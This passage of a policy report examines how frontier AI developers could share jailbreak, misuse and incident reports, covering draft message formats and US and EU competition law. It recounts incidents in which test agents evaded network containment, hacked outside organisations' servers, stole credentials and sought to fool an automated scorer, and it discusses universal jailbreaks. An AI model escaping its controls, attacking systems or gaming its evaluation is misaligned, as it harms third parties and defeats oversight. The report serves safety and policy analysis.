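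*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account based on the same report. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources to do all the testing.

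The standards for reporting incidents matter most for sharing, but it isn't clear who would receive the reports. If only the authority's staff received them, rivals would learn about an incident only when the staff chose to warn them. If all members received them, the authority would fill the gap in the Forum's agreement, which has no category for incidents.

Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, although a more capable model could bring them in later. Meta already belongs to the Forum, so the new body could start with a narrower group than the existing arrangement.

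Some developers who would be left out distrust the effort. Days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. His company competes with those developers and has something to lose, but Notabene raised much the same concern about TRUST's votes on new members.

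The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. FINRA can therefore fine a firm or end its business by expelling it. No published plan gives the AI body comparable powers, and a developer that disliked its decisions could apparently leave.

Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor working for several of these companies could find the same problem at two of them, but confidentiality terms would normally stop it from telling either one about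 the other.

### The White House clearinghouse for software flaws

Advanced models can find large numbers of security flaws in ordinary software, including software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. In July 2026 the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about such flaws and coordinate their responses. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) traces the group to a June order in which President Trump told the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up.

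Forum members report weaknesses in AI models, while this clearinghouse collects weaknesses that AI models have found in other software. For example, two developers' models might find the same flaw in a hospital's record system. If both developers report it to the clearinghouse, the hospital can deal with it once, and the developers avoid duplicating work.

Developers of open models can take part, which could give the group a wider reach than the Forum. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, did not name the developers involved. The announcement also left open which agency keeps the reports and whether a company that submits one gets any legal protection.

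Rival AI developers have less reason to withhold flaws they find in other companies' software. A flaw in hospital software, for example, embarrasses its maker, and the AI developer that found the flaw can take some credit.

### Three designs for wider sharing

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed going further. Their proposals mostly follow three designs, which differ in who would control the information:

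| Design | Who holds the data | Who may join | What protects the company that shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and analysis centre | A central organisation, usually a non-profit | Companies in the industry that the centre admits | Removal of the sender's name, and limits on passing reports on |
| Government threat fusion centre | Government agencies | Agencies and selected developers, with security clearances for secret material | Government secrecy rules, and any promise not to use the reports against the sender |
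| Direct sharing of incidents and near misses | The developers themselves | The companies that sign the agreement | Confidentiality terms, and clearer competition law |

**Information sharing and analysis centres** already exist in banking, electricity and other industries. Member companies report cyberattacks to the centre. Its staff look for patterns and warn the other members, after removing details that identify the victim. Many centres label each warning to show how far a recipient may pass it on. The strictest label limits a warning to the people who receive it. The American agencies marked their advisory on distillation with one of the same labels, "TLP:CLEAR", which lets anyone share it. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI centre of this kind, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

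For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. "Dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, behind simpler projects such as an open library of security tools. The experts apparently consider sharing valuable but expensive to do well. The sample is small, and some of the researchers who ran the survey work for companies that sell AI security services. They disclose that several recommendations, such as auditing and red-teaming, could bring those companies business, but sharing isn't one of their examples.

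A centre could admit many more companies than the Forum does, including cloud providers and businesses that build products on other companies' models. It could also accept incident reports. But removing names from these reports would protect frontier developers less than it protects banks. Thousands of banks might have suffered the same attack, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a rival's engineers will often be able to recognise a model from a description of how it failed.

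**A government threat fusion centre**, which Hersman (2026) argues for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, would combine what intelligence agencies know with what developers know. The agencies have secret information about which states and groups are trying to use AI for weapons, and the developers know what their models can do and what their users ask for. Hersman argues that the two sides already have reasonable ways to share information about cyberattacks, at least when it isn't secret, but have no established channel for biological threats.

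Hersman's main example is a dispute from June 2026. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the cause was a jailbreak that worked only in narrow cases, and it restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts.

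Hersman notes that other organisations have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate one "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology has argued for giving frontier developers national security intelligence, and the Center for a New American Security recommends more sharing with the industry in general.

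The June dispute also shows the difficulty with this design, because a developer that reports a jailbreak to a government centre gives the information to the same government that withdrew two models over one. Hersman herself describes the government's conduct as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and sees closer ties as the remedy. Closer ties could work if the centre could not pass reports to the officials who restrict models. But officials who learned of a dangerous flaw would be under great pressure to act on it, and the public would probably want them to.

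A fusion centre also might not help rivals learn from one another, because it could send each developer secret warnings about hostile states without telling it what the others had reported.

**Direct sharing of incidents and near misses** would leave the government out. Felstead proposes that developers tell one another about safety failures, including those that caused no harm. For example, if one developer reported that a model had tried to switch off its monitoring software during testing, others could check their own models for the same behaviour before releasing them. Felstead expects companies to learn faster and avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

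He thinks the Forum is useful for high-level principles and some information sharing, but that direct relationships allow deeper cooperation and binding commitments. He also lists more ambitious steps, such as pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a set danger threshold. A pause agreement would depend heavily on honest incident reports, since the other companies would need to know that a model had crossed the threshold.

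Felstead describes these arrangements only in general terms and leaves a formal agreement to later work. A binding contract could come closer to the Travel Rule than anything AI developers have now, because it could require each company to report defined events to its rivals by a deadline. But it would bind only the companies that signed it. Its confidentiality terms also couldn't stop a court from ordering disclosure, so a plaintiff might later use a developer's candid report to its rivals against it.

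## What could a shared AI safety message say?

Developers have to agree on what goes into a message and who receives it, whichever of these designs they choose. For crypto exchanges, the law sets the contents and the transfer determines the recipient. A report of a jailbreak or an accident during testing has no obvious recipient, so someone has to choose one.

### Finding the right recipient

It can be hard to know whom to warn about an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company didn't know which model powered the agent, so it had no particular developer to warn. It went to law enforcement and published a description of the break-in.

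The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, so each company had evidence that the other could have recognised.

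The simplest option is to send every message to every member. This could work for six companies, but a larger group would get more irrelevant messages and have more leaks.

Alternatively, a central body could choose. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would take reports of jailbreaks, grade them and notify all affected developers at once. The developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

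A company could also ask a question before sharing details, as exchanges do on the Korean network CODE. Hugging Face could have asked developers whether they recognised a server name, then given the details only to the one that did. The same approach suits banned accounts, since many rivals will never have dealt with the banned user.

Contracts can stop a jailbreak report from reaching other affected companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers who find jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but only under confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a researcher who signs one may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such disclosure.

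### A misuse report

The three drafts below are illustrations. The first uses the earlier example of a group that opened forty accounts to get help writing ransomware.

| Field | What developer A fills in |
|---|---|
| Number, date and version | 0147, 3 December 2026, version 1 |
| Sender | A's misuse team, with a contact who can answer questions |
| Who may see it | Named misuse investigators at the recipient, who may not pass it on |
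| Type of misuse | Attempts to get help with ransomware |
| Behaviour | Forty accounts opened in two days, with nearly identical requests |
| Account indicators | Coded versions of email addresses and payment details |
| Network origin | Internet addresses used, with dates |
| Confidence | High that the accounts belong together; moderate about their purpose |
| Action taken | A banned all forty accounts; two users have appealed |
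| Permitted use | Review matching accounts, but do not ban anyone on this report alone |
| Expiry | Delete after 90 days unless A renews the report |

The behaviour, account and network fields follow a list that the Center for a New American Security drew up for companies trying to stop distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the list, which also includes hashed prompts.

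Developers would have to agree on what counts as misuse. In slides on AI incident databases for the US standards agency NIST, McGregor proposes treating a request as a security incident if the hosted model is "not supposed to service" it. Under that definition, the ransomware group would fall under the Frontier Model Forum's category of threats even if it bypassed no safeguards. But developers have different usage policies, so a request could be an incident at one company and allowed at another.

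Unlike a Travel Rule message, a misuse report is also an accusation.

### A jailbreak signature

| Field | What developer A fills in |
|---|---|
| Models affected | A's current model; one open model that A also tested |
| Area of harm | Cyberattacks |
| Breadth | Universal, meaning that it works for many kinds of harmful request |
| Severity | A grade on a shared scale |
| How to recognise it | A short description of the pattern, or a detector that the recipient can run |
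| Fix | What A changed, and how many attempts still succeed |
| Earliest publication | 1 March 2027, or once all affected developers have a fix |
| Full prompts and test cases | Held separately, for named safety staff who need them |

A severity grade is useful only if companies mean the same thing by it. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want other developers to help extend it to more kinds of serious harm. They also point out that developers have a reason to grade their own flaws leniently, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. An independent grader would reduce this bias but would need access to working attacks.

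### An incident report

Enough information about the Hugging Face case is public to fill in a realistic incident report. The entries below rely mainly on OpenAI's technical report and leave out how the agents broke in.

| Field | What OpenAI could have filled in by late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| What happened | Models in an internal cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face |
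| When | Internet access from 8 July; main break-in from 11 to 13 July; OpenAI found the connection on 20 July |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol; both had reduced safeguards |
| Harm to others | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Harm to OpenAI | Agents gained administrator access to part of its research systems; no effect on customer data |
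| Contributing conditions | Tasks that might have no solution, a great deal of computing time, and a way for separate agents to exchange messages |
| Missed warnings | In late May a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet; in late June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| Response | OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model and restricted network access |
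| What others should check | Whether their own test models have reached the internet or communicated without permission |
| Still uncertain | Why the agents attacked Hugging Face |

The contributing conditions are probably the most useful entry for a rival. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Another developer could act on this by removing tasks that seem impossible or letting its models give up.

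The uncertain entry matters because OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. In August, investigators from two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already produce those answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A rival that relied on the July explanation might have looked only for stolen answers.

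A message therefore needs a version number, and corrections have to reach everyone who received the original. Waiting for a complete account would be worse than sending an early one and correcting it, since a rival made good use of OpenAI's first version within two days.

### Do one developer's problems occur at others?

Sharing a jailbreak is worthwhile only if it might work on someone else's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The researchers combined simple, public techniques. This shows that similar methods can defeat more than one model, but not how likely a particular jailbreak found on one model is to work on another. There are few public figures on that for current models.

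Even a low chance that a jailbreak works on another developer's model could justify a warning, because the recipient can test it. A failed attempt takes little effort and harms nobody. A fix for one developer's model may also work on another's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, in reply to Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines.

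There is better evidence that incidents recur. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet. Its review of 141,006 test runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. In the following weeks, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

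The technical causes were different. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, while Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake. A message that described only OpenAI's flaw would have led Anthropic to look for the wrong thing. Anthropic benefited from the more general question of whether any of its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. For this reason, the draft has a field for what other developers should check.

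This exchange happened through public blog posts, so it doesn't show that a private network would have worked better. But OpenAI had to disclose an incident that the victim had already made public, and private messages might be more useful for accidents that no outsider has noticed.

### What computers can match

A recipient can't check every message against every account by hand, so software has to find possible matches. The simplest method uses hashes, the fixed-length codes introduced earlier. Two companies can hash the same email address and compare the codes without sending the address itself.

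Exact matching works well for things that attackers reuse. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through identical credentials, a server name and an account. Exact matching works badly for prompts, because changing a comma produces a completely different hash. An attacker can ask an AI model for a hundred rewordings of a prompt, and a hash of the original will match none of them.

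Similarity measures can catch reworded attacks. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists, and flags any prompt whose list is close enough to a known attack's. But a security teacher's question may be close to a criminal's. If the developer requires a closer match, the software raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

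Behavioural indicators track what accounts do, such as when they open and how they pay, rather than the wording of their prompts. They would catch the ransomware group even if it rewrote every prompt, but they might also wrongly flag forty students who signed up for the same course.

False alarms outnumber real matches when attacks are rare. Suppose a developer receives 100 million prompts a day and 1,000 of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the attack prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. Exchange B has a much easier task under the Travel Rule because it compares one name with the records of one account.

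Automated searches can also miss incidents, even in a company's own records. Anthropic used AI agents to search its test runs and overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it found these transcripts while collecting transcripts for METR, and that they revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. A rival searching its own records with only a short description of an incident will probably miss more.

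### Users' data and wrong accusations

The misuse report leaves out names and conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and other people who have not agreed to have their information shared, and another developer rarely needs the text to recognise a pattern of misuse. The report does include coded email addresses, which are still personal data under the GDPR if a recipient can use them to identify someone.

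The developer would rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, as in other voluntary sharing, and would also have to tell people who receives their data, or at least what kinds of recipient. A privacy policy that mentioned only suppliers and the police wouldn't cover disclosure to rival developers. Separate restrictions on data about criminal offences could apply to a report that an identifiable person tried to write ransomware.

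Hashing the addresses gives limited protection, as it does for the wallet addresses on TRUST's server. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from recovering the addresses, but not other members that hold the key. More advanced cryptography lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest, which would fit the approach of asking first.

A mistaken report shared between developers could do more damage than a mistaken ban by one of them. A person banned by mistake can normally use another developer's model, but because there are only a few frontier developers, a shared report could shut them out of most of the best models. The GDPR gives people some protection against fully automated decisions with serious enough effects, and someone who needs these models for work might be able to rely on it.

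Hugging Face's experience shows how easily such a mistake could happen. When the company tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company used an open model on its own computers instead. Nobody reported Hugging Face to other developers, but an automatic sharing system might have listed it as a suspect, even though it was the victim. Researchers who test safeguards run a similar risk, because their work usually breaks the developer's usage policy.

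The draft reduces this risk by banning automatic action and setting an expiry date. If A's user wins an appeal, A must also withdraw the report from every recipient. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. A sharing network could likewise publish how many reports its members withdrew, so outsiders could see how often the reports were wrong.

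### Dangerous details and trade secrets

If a message about a jailbreak has enough detail for a recipient to reproduce the attack, anyone who steals the message can reproduce it too. Developers can reduce this danger by sending all recipients a short alert and giving the full prompts only to staff who have to fix a model.

How long the details should stay secret depends on who has to fix the problem. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities in its own systems before it announced the break-in. Its later report included specific lines of code, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A jailbreak's prompts remain dangerous until every affected model is fixed, and copies of an open model that people have already downloaded may never be fixed.

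Companies also have to protect the victims. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. OpenAI's report calls one affected company "Organization 1".

A report is less useful if it leaves out the instructions the model was given. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave its agents. Prompts can matter a great deal. Anthropic, for example, had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, which led them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A rival could learn from a summary of the instructions without seeing the exact text.

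Companies may also leave things out to protect trade secrets. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased other passages and found that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This suggests that a company can keep some secrets and still produce a useful report. But OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR acknowledges considering how its choices might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

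Even a redacted report can reveal a developer's plans. Rivals learned from OpenAI's report that it had an unreleased model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI could have described the model less precisely, but the model's persistence helps explain the incident.

### Existing formats compared with IVMS101

IVMS101 can have fixed fields because every transfer involves the same few facts. No single AI format covers all three drafts, but existing formats cover parts of them.

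| Format | What it describes | Where it would help | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVMS101 | The people and companies in a transfer | A model for standard names and codes | Fields for behaviour, evidence or harm |
| STIX | Cyber threats, in a form that software can read | Account and network indicators in a misuse report | Standard fields for AI incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems | A shared name for the technique behind a jailbreak | A complete message about one case |
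| OECD framework and ISO/IEC draft | An AI incident and its effects | The incident report | Enough information about security |

STIX is a common language for cyber threat reports. The security company Security Arsenal argues that AI incidents don't fit neatly into traditional sharing, which was built for internet addresses, file hashes and domain names. That is a fair point about a jailbreak, which may be only a way of phrasing a request. But the ransomware group's internet addresses would fit well, and STIX lets users add new kinds of object.

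ATLAS is a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It gives each attack technique an identifier, so two developers can use the same label for it. MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents, in which companies submit cases and receive anonymised information about others. The scheme is closer to a network than the catalogue is, but a developer needs more than a general technique number to know which prompts to block.

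The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has written a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning it into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. Slides published by NIST describe the working draft as a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for describing an incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed its own list of components as the basis of mandatory reports.

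The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that the common framework lacks information that security teams need. The paper separates accidental incidents from security incidents, which an attacker causes on purpose. The Hugging Face case was both an accident in an OpenAI test and an intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, although no person had ordered the attack. A form that allowed only one category would leave out either the accident or the intrusion.

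The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to a working exchange. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is developing it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face helped write the draft, which came out two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notices to affected organisations, and detection rules that members' software could apply directly.

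The draft also includes deadlines, which the AI incident formats above don't set. Cybersecurity Dive lists 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. If these deadlines run from discovery, they would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI published its first account the day after it found the connection. The longer delay came earlier, during the week when OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

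## What does competition law let AI developers exchange?

These messages would pass between competitors, so a developer's lawyers will want to know whether competition law permits them. US competition (antitrust) law generally lets rivals warn each other about jailbreaks and attacks, but it is much less likely to allow an agreement to delay a model's release. Some useful cooperation falls between these two, and a bill in Congress would protect it.

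### How US law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to publish a jailbreak or postpone a model doesn't violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. When two or more companies act together, courts can infer an agreement from their behaviour even if they never signed anything.

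Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider whether the companies had a good reason for it.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason":

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, often by showing that the companies have power over the market.
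2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by improving their products.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

The penalties make lawyers cautious. A company can face a fine of $100 million or more for a criminal violation, and an individual can face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for per se offences, but customers and competitors can also sue over other agreements and recover three times their losses.

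### Why a jailbreak report differs from an agreement to delay

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even exchanging prices isn't automatically illegal. Courts look at what kind of information the companies exchanged, how recent and specific it was, and how few companies compete in the market. They worry that rivals who know each other's plans may compete less, even if they never agree to. For example, if developer A tells developer B that its next model won't be ready until March, B has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices.

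Sharing a jailbreak signature carries little of this risk. B learns how an attack works, but not what A will charge or when A will release a model. If B then fixes its own model, its customers get a better product, which counts as a benefit to competition under the rule of reason.

Misuse reports also have a helpful precedent in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement companies had told one another about building contractors who were abusing a type of contract to get more cement than they were entitled to. The Supreme Court found that sharing this information to prevent fraud was lawful, but the companies had not agreed to refuse anyone's business. If AI developers agreed to ban any user whom one of them had banned, a rejected user could call it a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. The draft misuse report's rule against banning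 anyone based on the report alone therefore also reduces the antitrust risk.

| What the developers do | Likely treatment in the US | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak signature | Rule of reason, with low risk | Adding release dates or product plans |
| Share a misuse report | Rule of reason, with low to moderate risk | Agreeing that everyone will ban the same user |
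| Share an incident report | Rule of reason, with low to moderate risk | Describing an unreleased model in more detail than necessary |
| Warn of a dangerous capability | Rule of reason, with moderate risk | Revealing how far ahead a company is and when it will release |
| Agree to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | Keeping the agreement secret, or applying it to ordinary products |

An agreement to delay a release is different because customers would get a product later than they would under competition. Such an agreement could resemble a limit on output, one of the classic per se offences, as Just Security acknowledges in its case for the bill. The Department of Justice has treated a slowdown in technology as an antitrust matter before. In 1969 it sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls, and they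 settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Both cases involve rivals agreeing to slow down, although the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would delay a product in order to protect the public.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the rule of reason doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance if they could show that the delay improved the product for its buyers,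 for instance by giving the developers time to fix a security flaw.

### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement whose object is anticompetitive is illegal without proof of its effects, much like a per se offence in the US, except that companies can in principle still defend it. They have to show that it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Companies assess this themselves and may have to defend their assessment later. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

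A company can risk breaking EU competition law by receiving information too, even if it shares nothing in return. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission presumes that a company that hears a rival's commercial plans will take them into account. The company can rebut this by objecting clearly or reporting the disclosure to the authorities. A technical description of a jailbreak isn't a commercial plan, so sharing one should raise few problems in the EU either.

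The EU has also punished companies for limiting technical progress. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so. The Commission told them which technical exchanges it considered lawful. AI developers could probably agree on a common format for incident reports, but they would risk breaking competition law if they also agreed that none of them would test more thoroughly than the others.

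### Why the Travel Rule networks largely avoid the question

Crypto exchanges also give rivals valuable commercial information. Exchange B learns from A's message that Mina trades crypto through A. If exchanges swapped customer names voluntarily, a competition authority might suspect them of dividing up the market.

The legal duty removes most of this suspicion. A sends Mina's details because the law requires it, so there is no need to explain the exchange by a secret bargain with B. Lawmakers have also specified which data to send. The list doesn't include prices or product plans, and EU law bans commercial use of the data. EU competition law generally doesn't hold companies responsible for conduct that the law requires if it leaves them no choice.

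This protection doesn't extend to choices the law leaves open. For example, TRUST lets existing members vote on applicants, which no Travel Rule law requires. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that let newspapers in a news-sharing association obstruct their local competitors' applications to join. An exchange rejected by TRUST could try a similar argument. An incident-sharing network for AI developers would need fair admission rules for the same reason, whether or not the law required developers to share.

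### Does the law deter developers from sharing?

The best evidence that antitrust concerns deter AI developers from talking to each other comes from Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. According to Just Security, he said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Meserole was describing his own organisation, and its members had a strong commercial reason to have that conversation, so something must have held them back.

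In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law, and on when the public can obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. Changing antitrust law alone would therefore leave other legal obstacles in place. Meserole said he wasn't advocating specific policy measures, but his members would benefit from clearer rules.

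The companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies weighed benefits against harms, and included a "safety zone" for many collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. A group of the leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit, so they lost a useful explanation but not a firm protection. The agencies have since asked for comments on replacement guidelines, and several research organisations have urged them to cover AI security.

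Other ways to get reassurance often take months. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on a rival's model needs an answer much sooner, and may decide not to contact the rival if that requires a long legal review. Just Security adds that this is especially hard for startups with few lawyers, although it relies partly on off-the-record remarks by developers' employees. The article was also written by people with a stake in the matter, whose Law Reform Institute developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

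The opposing view is that existing law already permits most of what developers want to share. The agencies took a similar position on cyber threats in April 2014, after companies' lawyers had warned that sharing threat information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In a joint statement quoted by Just Security, they said that antitrust law did not, and should not, prevent companies from legitimately warning one another. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. They also cited a 2000 letter in which the Department of Justice approved an electricity research institute's plan to share such information.

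Most of that reasoning also applies to jailbreak signatures, but the agencies were writing about threats to computer networks and have issued no equivalent statement about AI. Their reasoning doesn't cover warnings about dangerous capabilities, because describing what an unreleased model can do may reveal a business plan.

The Forum's record also suggests that antitrust law isn't a complete barrier. Its members signed their sharing agreement after working with their lawyers for about a year, and say they have exchanged jailbreaks under it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Developers may also find antitrust a convenient explanation for not telling rivals about embarrassing failures. Even Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. The evidence that antitrust law deters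 developers is strongest for joint action against distillation and for coordinated delays, and weakest for simple warnings about jailbreaks.

### What the July 2026 bill would change

On 23 July 2026, two U.S. senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to exempt some AI security cooperation from antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create a safe harbour, which legally protects companies that cooperate under stated conditions. It would not require companies to share anything. Like the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which its sponsors modelled it, the bill would protect both the exchange of information and practical help, such as lending staff or software.

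The exemption covers six kinds of risk:

| Covered risk | An example that would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or a company it controls, steals, distills or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A Chinese state-controlled company copies a frontier model's hacking abilities |
| AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak gets a model to explain how to produce a pathogen |
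| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or public health | An agent shuts down a water treatment plant |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down | A model disables its monitoring software |
| AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the results above | An agent that trains its own successor removes safeguards against weapons |
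| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation | A security flaw exposes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour |

The Hugging Face incident would fit the fourth category, because OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to contain them. The ransomware group would probably fit the second, although the bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon". A jailbreak that only helps people write fake product reviews would fit none of the categories. Developers could still warn one another about it, but ordinary antitrust law would apply.

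The list also limits what developers can do together about distillation. An American startup that copies a rival's model isn't a covered nation, so the large developers couldn't use the exemption to act against it unless the copying created one of the other listed risks. Without this limit, large developers might use security cooperation against smaller competitors.

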